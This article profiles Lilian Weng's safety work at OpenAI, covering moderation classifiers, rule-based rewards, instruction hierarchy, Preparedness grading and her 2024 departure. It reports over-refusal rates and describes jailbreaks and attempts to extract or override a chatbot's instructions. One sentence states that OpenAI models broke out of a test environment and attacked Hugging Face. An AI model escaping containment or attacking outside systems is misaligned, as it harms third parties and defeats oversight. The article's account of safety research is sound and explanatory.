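# Lilian Weng at OpenAI: the Safety Systems team, her departure in November 2024 and her writing on AI safety

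## Weng's path at OpenAI and the making of the Safety Systems team

Lilian Weng is an AI researcher who led safety work at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, as its language models reached the general public. She worked there from early 2018 until November 2024, building first the applied research team and then Safety Systems, the team responsible for making deployed models safe. She left as vice president of research and safety. In 2025 she co-founded a start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She gave up her post there at the end of July 2026 and, according to The Next Web's *She left the AI race over her health*, returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better AI systems that then help build the next ones.

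Weng holds a doctorate in complex systems and networks from Indiana University Bloomington, and she worked at Dropbox and the lending company Affirm before OpenAI. The Org's *Lilian Weng*, a published career record, dates her arrival at OpenAI to February 2018. In her farewell note she recalls OpenAI's mission in 2017, which could be mistaken for the year she joined, but 2018 is almost certainly right. Rafieyan also gives 2018 in *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*, a Business Insider profile from October 2024. The Chinese technology site Huxiu, in *翁荔被爆重返OpenAI，24小时前，刚因身体原因从Thinking Machines Lab离职* (2026), counts nearly seven years at the company, which fits the six years and nine months from February 2018 to November 2024. If she had started in the summer of 2017, the total would have passed seven years. Most likely, 2017 was when the mission caught her interest.

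### From a robot hand to language models

Weng spent her first two and a half years at OpenAI on the robotics team, which wanted to teach a single human-like robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. The team used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error against a reward, and did all the training in simulation. No simulation matches a real hand exactly, so a network can learn tricks that work only in the simulator. To address this, the team used domain randomisation, varying the simulated conditions so widely that the real hand would be just one more variation for the network. In *The power of continuous learning* (2022), an interview with OpenAI, Weng said the hand solved the cube with "crazy amounts" of this randomisation and no real-world training data. She also stressed how many specialities the job had needed, from simulation and vision to firmware.

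At the beginning of 2021, Weng took over a new group, Applied AI Research, which worked on putting large language models to use. The group launched early versions of three services for outside developers. Fine-tuning let developers train a model further on their own examples, embeddings turned text into lists of numbers that software could use to find texts with similar meanings, and moderation flagged harmful content.

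When the interviewer asked which projects made her proudest, Weng picked the group's safety work, a smaller version of much of what Safety Systems later did. The team had built test data and tasks to measure how readily a pre-trained model produced hateful, sexual or violent text. It had written a detailed taxonomy of unwanted content and trained a classifier to detect it and give the reason. It was also trying out ways to make the models less likely to produce such text.

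She had also worked on bias in DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, which drew only women when asked for a nurse and only white people when asked for a professor. Weng and her colleagues designed a pipeline to reduce the bias and a procedure for people to judge how well it worked. She called the result "just a start".

### One team for deployed models

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and afterwards its leadership asked Weng to bring the company's safety work together in one team. The testing of GPT-4 suggests why a single team might help. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, OpenAI (2023) said that outside experts had red-teamed the model, deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour out of it. Some compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on the same weapons-related questions and found that it shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without a loss of accuracy.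 Cybersecurity specialists found that it could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks on them. It was better at writing deceptive messages if the attacker supplied background on the target. OpenAI then trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious cybersecurity requests and expanded its monitoring. Red-teaming findings therefore had to reach the people who trained the model, and then the people who monitored how customers used it.

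Safety Systems trained models to behave safely, wrote evaluations to measure whether they did, ran red teaming, monitored use after release and responded quickly when something went wrong. Its technical output included a moderation classifier and a training method called rule-based rewards. Part of the work was coordination. In a later job advertisement, *Program Manager, Safety*, OpenAI sought someone to track safety reviews and tables of risks through each launch, and to gather the views of research, product, engineering, legal and policy staff.

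Huxiu, citing Weng's farewell note, reported that the team started from nothing and had more than 80 people by the time she left. In the note, she credited the team with safety work on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the voice features and the reasoning model o1. Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon professor who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, later told the court in the 2026 trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that around 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. The two figures are more than a year apart, so they don't give an exact share, but Weng's team was probably a large part of OpenAI's safety staff.

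### Where Safety Systems stopped and other teams began

One of the two other teams working on safety in 2023 was Superalignment, led by OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. It focused on systems much smarter than people. Training methods at the time relied on people to judge a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models became more capable than the people judging them. The team had four years to solve the problem, and OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by June 2023. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at scale.

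In October 2023, OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* announced the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, an MIT professor on leave, to track and forecast catastrophic risks from the most capable models. In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk that December, Madry (2023) distinguished the three teams by who does the harm. Safety Systems worried about "bad people exploiting our systems", Superalignment about bad AIs harming people, and his own team, he joked, about "bad people doing bad things with AI". The first and third descriptions overlap, since someone who uses ChatGPT to plan a cyberattack fits both. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* divides the work by generation of model instead, assigning today's models to Safety Systems and superintelligence to Superalignment. That is tidier, but it doesn't really separate Safety Systems from Preparedness either,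 since a model that Preparedness tested in the spring could be released to customers by the summer.

The clearest border between them was one of function: Preparedness measured severe risks, and Safety Systems was among the teams that had to bring them down. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out the procedure. Preparedness would grade each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical in four areas:

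- cybersecurity
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- persuasion
- autonomy, meaning the model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people

Each model would get two grades, one before safeguards and one after. The first grade was meant to reflect the worst known case, so the testers would also use versions of the model they had fine-tuned for a particular misuse. OpenAI could release a model only if the second grade was medium or lower in every area, and could continue developing it only if that grade was high or lower.

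A model that would let anyone with basic training in biology create a biological threat was graded "high" in the second area. OpenAI could release such a model only after safeguards had lowered its grade to medium, and building safeguards was largely the job of Weng's team. The top grade for autonomy, "critical", applied to a model that could, for example, conduct AI research entirely by itself. OpenAI's stated reason was that this might set off a runaway cycle of self-improvement. The category was therefore an early official treatment of the subject Weng returned to OpenAI to work on in 2026.

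Neither team made the final decision on a release. Preparedness reported to a Safety Advisory Group, which had members from across the company and made recommendations. "Company leadership makes the final decisions", OpenAI (2024) wrote in a safety update on 21 May 2024, and the board of directors oversaw those decisions. For models above a certain level of capability, a joint board with Microsoft also had to approve deployment.

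### The summer of 2024

By the date of that update the three-way division had already broken down. Sutskever and Leike announced their departures in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded Superalignment and moved some of its members to other teams. Leike complained publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Some of Superalignment's subject matter has since turned up in Safety Systems, although Weng's team began as the one for present-day products. OpenAI's *Technical Lead, Safety Research*, an undated job advertisement for a group within Safety Systems, describes work on evaluations that detect misalignment or "inner goals" in a model, and on ways to help people oversee long-running tasks.

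On 28 May the board set up a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. Five members of staff joined them. OpenAI (2024) listed Weng among these as head of Safety Systems, along with Madry, the alignment scientist John Schulman, the security chief Matt Knight and the chief scientist Jakub Pachocki. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes. It could make recommendations to the full board but could not stop a release by itself. Counting Altman, six of the nine original members worked for the company whose practices they were to examine, and Weng ran one of the teams under review. These members knew the work in detail, but their jobs clearly made the committee less independent.

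Then, in July, OpenAI moved Madry out of Preparedness. Accounts of the move differ more in tone than in substance. CNBC reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* that the company had "removed" him and given him a job focused on AI reasoning, while Altman wrote on X that Madry was starting a very important research project. OpenAI told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. Less than a week after the decision, a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety at the company. Their letter came too late to have caused the move, but the move still looked bad two months after the end of Superalignment.

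Altman put two executives, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Weng, in charge of Preparedness and described the change as "part of unifying our safety work", according to a news agency report carried by NDTV. The report, citing The Information, added that a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, would manage much of the team's work. This suggests that Weng and Quiñonero Candela set the direction and Patwardhan ran the team day to day, though OpenAI did not publicly say who did what. Rafieyan mentions only Weng, writing that she took over the team as part of a broader effort to consolidate safety research under her. That seems a fair description of the general trend, but it overstates her role in Preparedness.

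In August she became vice president of research and safety. A reasonable argument for the merger was that the people who found a severe risk and the people who had to reduce it would now report to the same executive. The argument against it is that an executive responsible for the safeguards has some interest in a favourable assessment of them, and Preparedness had been the team that assessed them. The merger was still in place after she left. When OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the post would be in the Safety Systems organisation, which Johannes Heidecke by then led as Weng's successor. When he left in July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese as "VP of Research and Safety". The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) calls this a newly created role, but Weng had held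 the same title two years earlier.

The committee finished its review that September, and the board then reorganized it. On the 16th, OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would become an independent oversight body of the board, chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Seligman and the retired general Paul Nakasone as members. Unlike the old committee, the new body could, together with the full board, delay a model's release until OpenAI had dealt with the safety concerns. It would also approve the criteria a model had to meet before launch. Morris (2024) reported for Fortune the next day, in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*, that Altman was no longer a member.

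The new list also left out Weng and the other four staff members. OpenAI wrote that "representatives" of its safety and security teams would meet the committee regularly, so someone in her position would have briefed it from outside. Rafieyan's profile describes her as still serving on the committee in October, but it was probably out of date, and OpenAI's own announcement is the better authority. If so, Weng served for less than four months and left before the committee had the power to delay a release.

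## Two systems from her teams: the moderation classifier and rule-based rewards

OpenAI has published detailed accounts of two systems that Weng's teams built. The moderation classifier reads text and estimates how likely it is to fall into categories such as hate or self-harm. It powered the applied research group's moderation service, known as the moderation endpoint. Rule-based rewards are a way of training a chatbot. A language model checks each answer against written rules, and the result counts towards the chatbot's reward. Weng was one of three equal contributors among the classifier paper's eight authors. She was listed last of the ten authors on the rule-based rewards paper, a place that usually goes to the senior researcher.

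### Finding rare harms in ordinary traffic

Nearly all the text that passes through OpenAI's models is harmless, which makes it hard to train a classifier to recognize the harmful part. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. People labelling random prompts would spend almost all their time on text that didn't help the classifier learn either category.

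The team first defined what counted as harmful, using a taxonomy with five main categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Sexual content, hate and violence are graded by severity. For hate, the top grade covers threats and calls for violence, the next covers derogatory stereotypes, and the lowest covers acceptable text, such as a neutral statement about a group or hate speech quoted for comment. The classifier produces eight scores, one for each main category and one each for sexual content involving minors, hateful threats and extremely graphic violence. No such taxonomy suits every use. For example, "I will kill you" counts as violence, but a novelist may have good reason to write it.

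To find examples worth labelling, the team used active learning, which means choosing what people should label next so that their effort goes where the model learns most. It drew a large random sample of production text, masked personal information and scored everything with the latest version of the classifier. Three pipelines then selected texts in parallel:

- a random draw, which kept part of the training data close to real traffic
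- a draw from texts that scored above a threshold in some category and so were probably harmful
- a draw of texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain

The team pooled the results and weighted each group of texts by the square root of its size to keep the mix varied. A group of 10,000 texts therefore counts ten times as much as a group of 100, instead of a hundred times.

Markov and colleagues compared this procedure with random selection. They started both from 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, each time scoring 500,000 production texts and labelling about 2,000 of them. Around 40% of the texts chosen by active learning had at least one harmful label, against 3.4% of the random ones. The gain ranged from about 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats, and was 20.6 times for self-harm. At the 0.04% rate, 10,000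 random prompts would contain about 4 cases of self-harm, while 10,000 chosen by active learning would contain about 82. This estimate is rough because the rate and the gain come from different samples.

Rarity also makes it hard to check the labellers, since someone who marked every prompt as free of self-harm would be right 99.96% of the time. So the auditors ignored overall accuracy and, for each category, rechecked ten texts that labellers had marked as harmful and ten that the classifier considered probably harmful. To catch older mistakes, the team split its training data in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other. Auditors then checked a sample of the texts whose scores conflicted with their labels. If more than 30% of the sampled labels were wrong, the whole disputed batch went back for relabelling.

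The team still had too few examples for some categories, so it generated more with GPT-3. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the type of text, the writing level and a required word, and the team varied these to get different results. But adding uncurated synthetic text twice the size of the labelled dataset made the classifier worse.

Other synthetic examples were meant to correct a bias. Early versions of the classifier gave a high hate score to the bare phrase "black women." The team wrote templates for sentences that called someone or something selfish or foolish. These sentences were hateful when the subject was a demographic group but harmless when it was an object such as a black blanket, so the classifier had to learn that neither the group nor the insult was enough by itself to make a sentence hateful.

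After Markov and colleagues added 69,000 curated examples, the classifier's average area under the precision-recall curve for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags. The area combines the two across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1.

That gain belongs to a basic classifier trained without any labelled production text. The team also tried domain adversarial training, which pushes a model to represent public and production text in the same way. With it, the same synthetic examples lowered the hate score slightly, from 0.491 to 0.476. Adding 60,000 labelled production examples helped far more, raising the basic classifier's score to 0.843 on hate and from 0.086 to 0.621 on self-harm. The area measures how well the classifier detects hate, not how fair it is.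 The team reported that the bias had only partly gone. The word "gay" could still make the classifier rate a text higher for hate, and "her" could make it rate a text higher for sexual content.

They also compared the classifier with Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. OpenAI's model was better at detecting hate in two outside datasets, one of tweets and one from a white supremacist forum. Perspective did better in most categories on Jigsaw's own data. A classifier does best on text labelled using the definitions it was trained on, so neither result shows which was better in general. OpenAI's definitions came from a largely American context, and only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English.

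### Turning a policy into a reward

The classifier could recognise a request for suicide methods, but it couldn't teach a chatbot how to answer one. Chatbots usually learned this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a chatbot's answers, a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the chatbot trains to get high scores from that model. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found the method hard to control. In one experiment, some raters ranking answers to self-harm messages preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline, which wouldn't have helped people elsewhere. Fixing such a problem often meant collecting new rankings.

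Weng described the same frustration in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research*. Her colleagues spent a long time discussing the details of a policy, and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved". She also answered the objection that a model shouldn't be in charge of another model's safety. She argued that people can't reliably follow an instruction to pick the safer answer, and that once you make it precise enough for them, you have the rules you would give a model anyway. Her argument is convincing for the tone of a refusal, but less so for situations that the rules' writers didn't foresee, where a person might notice that something is wrong.

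The method breaks a policy into propositions, which are true-or-false statements about an answer. Examples are that it contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's morals, or that it answers the request. Rules then rank combinations of these, depending on what the request calls for:

- a hard refusal, for something like advice on violent crime: a brief apology and a plain statement that the model can't help
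- a soft refusal, for a message about wanting to self-harm: an apology that acknowledges the person's feelings but declines to give methods
- compliance, for harmless requests, including ones that only look dangerous

For a hard refusal, a short and polite "no" ranks above a judgmental one, and any answer with disallowed content ranks last.

A language model called the grader checks the propositions. It receives the conversation, the answer and a few worked examples, and it replies yes or no. The probability of a "yes" becomes a feature, a number between 0 and 1. Other features combine several propositions into the probability that the whole answer is, for example, ideal. The team asked many narrow questions because language models answered these more accurately than they applied a long policy all at once. Accuracy also rose sharply with the grader's size. The smallest model averaged 44%,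 worse than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. Two intermediate models averaged 68% and 75%, and the largest, which was comparable in size to GPT-4, averaged 94%.

The system then adds the features, each with its own weight, to the score from the ordinary reward model:

total reward = reward model score + (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

The reward model in the main experiments was trained only on rankings of helpfulness, which gave it no particular tendency to favour refusals. In an example with invented numbers, a user asks how to build a weapon, and the reward model gives a polite refusal 0.9 and full instructions 1.5. The grader estimates a probability of 0.9 that the refusal is ideal, and that feature has a weight of 1.0, so the refusal's total is 0.9 + 1.0 × 0.9 = 1.8. The grader estimates a probability of 0.95 that the instructions contain disallowed content, and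 that feature has a weight of −1.5, so their total is 1.5 − 1.5 × 0.95 = 0.075, well below the refusal's.

To find the real weights, the team generated four answers to each request and ranked them by the rules. For a request that called for a hard refusal, it generated one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one unsafe answer. An optimiser adjusted the weights until, as far as possible, the better answer in every pair scored at least 1 point higher. The invented refusal leads by 1.725, so that pair would need no adjustment. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, and a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes.

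The procedure used about 6,700 conversations, which the team selected with a moderation model trained much like the earlier classifier. Researchers labelled only 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions. For comparison, the team trained one model on helpfulness alone and another with human safety rankings of the same conversations. Researchers from the team then judged all three models without knowing which had written each answer.

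| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it falls sharply if either is low. Rule-based rewards scored highest because they avoided most over-refusal, which is refusing requests that the model should have answered. But the human-feedback model was safer, and a company that feared unsafe answers more than needless refusals could reasonably choose it. The helpfulness-only model also looks better in this test than it was, because 283 of the 353 requests were harmless. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, it avoided disallowed content only 69% of the time, compared with 96% for rule-based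 rewards and nearly 100% for human feedback.

The first version of the human-feedback model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the harmless conversations in its training data included a low-ranked refusal, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as good answers. The safety rankings had this effect even though they made up just 1% of the reward model's data. Mu and colleagues fixed the data by hand before the comparison. They argued that rule-based rewards avoid the problem by directly penalising each bad refusal the chatbot produces. Still, some of the human-feedback model's remaining over-refusal may come from that particular dataset, and better human rankings might have narrowed the gap.

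The authors wrote that the method suits behaviour that people can describe in clear rules, and that it would be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay. They also noted that it reduces human supervision and could amplify the grader's biases, so they suggested combining it with human feedback. Their automated tests reused the propositions from training, which is one reason they added the human evaluation. OpenAI wrote in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it had used the rewards since the launch of GPT-4, including for GPT-4o mini.

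### Which instructions a model should obey first

Weng was also the fourth of six authors on *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), which sets out what a model should do when its instructions conflict. The developer's system message takes priority over the user, and the user takes priority over text from websites and other tools. A car-sales chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it shouldn't comply if the customer tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on generated examples. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, the model learned to answer as if it had not seen the lower one. Defence against attempts to extract the system message improved by 63%. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, rose by over 30%, although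 the training data contained none. The model refused more harmless requests on two tests designed to look like attacks, and the team expected powerful attacks still to succeed.

OpenAI developed the idea further in March 2026, when *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* introduced a training dataset, IH-Challenge. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the dataset has four levels, with developers now below the system message, and simple Python scripts grade the answers instead of language models. Researchers have also tried five levels, in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which treats violations near the top as more severe.

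### Models that read the policy

With rule-based rewards, the grader was given the policy and the chatbot learned only from scores. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), published the month after Weng left, describes how the company began teaching the policy to the chatbot directly. Researchers put the relevant policy text in a reasoning model's prompt and collected its reasoning and answers. They then removed the policy from the prompt and trained the model on what remained, so that it learned to recall the rules and reason about them. Next, they used reinforcement learning with a reward model that was given the policy. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models and reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests. Weng was not an author, but several people from the earlier papers were, including Helyar and Wallace.

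For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward as well. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiplied a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful the answer is. When scores are added instead, a very helpful answer can make up for a violation. In the invented example, if the reward model had given the weapon instructions 3.5 instead of 1.5, their total would have been 2.075, more than the refusal's 1.8.

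Yuan and colleagues also shifted the focus from the request to the answer. The older o3 model gave detailed figures for igniting a firework charge from a distance when the question sounded technical, but refused a blunter request for the same information. A model trained with safe-completions can give general guidance and leave out the dangerous details. In a comparison of two models that differed only in safety training, outside reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completions model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completions model's answer more helpful in 53% of cases and the other model's in 30%. The safe-completions model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for illicit help, though Yuan and colleagues thought the extra failures were probably less harmful. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the method as the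 next step after rule-based rewards.

Moderation has moved in the same direction. A traditional classifier learns the policy only indirectly, from labelled examples, so it has to be retrained when the policy changes. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that take a policy and a text as input and reason about whether the text breaks the policy. Developers can write their own policies and revise them at any time. By March 2026, OpenAI was also offering ready-made policies to protect teenagers, as described in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

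OpenAI still used the older kind of classifier, mainly because reasoning is slow and takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it used small models like those behind the moderation endpoint to pick out relevant text, then passed that text to its internal reasoning model. It also acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples could still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard.

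The test results are mixed too. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an F1 score of 82.9% for both models on the test data that Markov and colleagues had released. When the larger model had to apply several policies at once and get every label right, it succeeded 46.3% of the time. Both models were weaker than the general models they came from on most tests of the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI considered this less important because users don't talk to the safeguard models directly. The weakness could still matter, because a moderation model reads text from people who may want to fool it.

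Agents that do professional work are a harder case. In *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe instructions from different sectors, gpt-oss-safeguard detected 50.5% on average, from 30% in government to 83% in the information sector. Qwen3Guard, a competing model, detected 10.9%. Speed may be easier to solve. *RealGuard* (2026) reasons in a model's internal representations and takes 27 to 57 milliseconds for a routine decision. That is 12.6 to 15.7 times faster than GuardReasoner, an earlier safeguard that writes out its reasoning.

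## The departure of November 2024, Thinking Machines Lab and the return to OpenAI

In a note to colleagues on 8 November 2024, which she also posted on X, Weng said she was leaving OpenAI and that her last day would be 15 November. She wrote that after about seven years she was ready to start fresh and explore something new, and she looked back on the growth of Safety Systems and its work on models from GPT-4 to o1. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company appreciated her contributions to safety research and technical safeguards, and was confident that Safety Systems would keep playing a key role.

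Huxiu revisited the note in 2026 and observed that she hadn't blamed a conflict over safety, a disagreement with management or commercial pressure. This is only weak evidence that she left for other reasons, since executives are usually polite in public about leaving a company, whatever happened in private.

### Whether she left over safety

The other departures of 2024 make it easy to suspect that Weng left over a disagreement about safety. Sutskever and Leike left in May. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). John Schulman, another co-founder, left that summer. Miles Brundage left in October (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He had led work on OpenAI's readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do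 most economically valuable work, and the company dissolved its AGI Readiness team when he resigned. Weng announced her departure about two weeks later. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete included her in its list of safety staff OpenAI had lost.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had quit OpenAI in April 2024, gave the only numbers. He told Goldman (2024), for *Exodus at OpenAI*, that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there were left. He thought people were "individually giving up" as the company turned towards products, and he described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI. His numbers were estimates, made partly from outside the company, and he said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that debate about the risks was crucial.

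Weng isn't among the 14 or so departures in Kokotajlo's count, because Goldman's article appeared in August, before she left in November. That count covered people who studied how to control future systems. Goldman noted that OpenAI had other staff working on the safety of its current models. Weng's team, Safety Systems, was mostly in that group, and it had been growing.

The separation wasn't complete, though. Todor Markov, Weng's co-author on the moderation classifier paper, was on Goldman's list of departures. Kokotajlo also complained that people focused on "AGI safety and preparedness" were "being increasingly marginalized", and by then Weng was one of the two executives in charge of Preparedness. If he was right, she would have seen it firsthand. But OpenAI made her a vice president that same month, which suggests that she wasn't being marginalized herself.

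Weng made no public criticism of OpenAI when she left, and that is probably better evidence about why she left than her politeness. People who leave OpenAI over safety have often said so publicly. Leike did, and so did David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team until he quit in 2026. Robinson then argued in The Atlantic that AI labs should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements but stopped in May 2024, so a contract is a less likely explanation for Weng's silence than it would have been a year earlier. Still, someone about to start a company in the same small industry has other reasons to stay on good terms with her former employer.

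Weng's departure resembles Murati's more than Leike's. Murati, the chief technology officer, resigned on 25 September 2024, saying she wanted "the time and space to do my own exploration" (O'Brien, 2024, *OpenAI Chief Technology Officer Mira Murati and 2 other execs are leaving*). Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, left at the same time. Weng gave much the same reason six weeks later, and by February she was in business with both of them. Schulman joined them too, although he was on Goldman's list of AGI safety departures. The simplest explanation is that Weng wanted to build something new with people she knew. She may also have had private doubts about safety at OpenAI, but nothing she said in public suggests that she did.

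### Who took over her posts

Johannes Heidecke succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems. He had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and was one of her co-authors on the rule-based rewards paper. The Next Web reports that he held the post for two years, but if he started when Weng left, he had held it for slightly less than that when he announced his own departure in July 2026.

Maxwell Zeff, who broke that story for Wired, had seen chief research officer Mark Chen's memo explaining the new arrangement to staff. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, until then vice president of research and head of alignment, who would become vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would be interim head of Safety Systems under her. Chen wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, and so had "bigger coordination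 challenges around safety" than ever. He wanted safety staff involved earlier in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation is less independent and has less power to delay a product.

Zeff described Glaese's job as an expanded role, so The Next Web seems to have introduced the mistaken idea that it was newly created. Weng had reached the same title through safety work, whereas Glaese was already a research executive when she took charge of the safety teams.

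Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Heidecke's departure along with those of Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band that keeps losing its drummers. Its timeline includes Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health and left about a year after Brundage. Five of the ten people who wrote the rule-based rewards paper had left OpenAI at least once by July 2026: Schulman, Weng, Vallone, Heidecke and Achiam.

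Preparedness changed leaders even more often. Quiñonero Candela, who had taken it over alongside Weng, led it for only a few months after she left. In April 2025 he announced on LinkedIn that he was an intern at OpenAI and had gone back to building things. Obsolete reported that he had given up the Preparedness job weeks earlier and that OpenAI had spread the work across several teams. The company advertised for a new head in December 2025 and hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026.

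In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (2026) for *OpenAI preparedness team*. The spokesperson said OpenAI had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

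Both accounts say that senior staff are responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether this still amounts to a team. Constantin objected in the original article that no single team now had the whole picture. According to OpenAI, Jain has it, but she also runs the organisation that builds the safeguards, the same mixture of duties that Weng took on in 2024. The spokesperson left out the word "interim", which may mean that Jain has the job permanently, though OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced it.

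| Period | Head of Safety Systems | Head of Preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to July 2024 | Weng | Madry |
| July to November 2024 | Weng | Quiñonero Candela and Weng |
| November 2024 to early 2025 | Heidecke | Quiñonero Candela |
| Early 2025 to February 2026 | Heidecke | No single head |
| February to July 2026 | Heidecke | Scandinaro |
| Since July 2026 | Jain, under Glaese | Separate leads for each subject, under Jain |

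### Thinking Machines Lab

Murati launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* names the other founders as Schulman, Zoph, Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. They wanted to make advanced AI easier to understand, customise and use, and emphasised people and AI working together. They also planned to improve safety by learning from real use, which was close to Weng's work at OpenAI.

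In July 2025, before it had a product, Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, one of the largest seed rounds up to that time. Analytics Insight reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round and that Accel, Nvidia, AMD and Jane Street also invested.

The lab's first product was Tinker, a platform on which customers train and fine-tune models. The lab later previewed models that respond to audio, video and text in real time. In 2026 it released Inkling, the first model it had trained itself, and published the weights so that others could run and adapt it. Inkling accepts text, images and audio. It is a mixture-of-experts model, so it sends each piece of input through only a few of its many specialised parts. It has 975 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, but uses only 41 billion at a time.

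It is unclear what Weng did on any of this. Thinking Machines never published a breakdown of its founders' duties, and Huxiu concluded that nobody outside the company could tell which product or model team she had led, if any. Her experience suggests safety work, while her personal blog in those years was mostly about reasoning and self-improvement, but neither is a reliable guide to her job. The record supports little more than calling her a co-founder who helped build the lab.

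Four of the six founders soon left the company. Tulloch went to Meta, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Murati replaced Zoph as chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, an engineer known for his work on open-source AI software. OpenAI confirmed to The Verge that Zoph has since left it a second time. When Weng left in July, only Murati and Schulman remained.

Huxiu, citing Business Insider, reported that 13 of Thinking Machines Lab's 42 founding members had left. The Next Web dates that figure to May, when it already included the first three co-founders to leave, so Weng's departure brought the total to at least 14.

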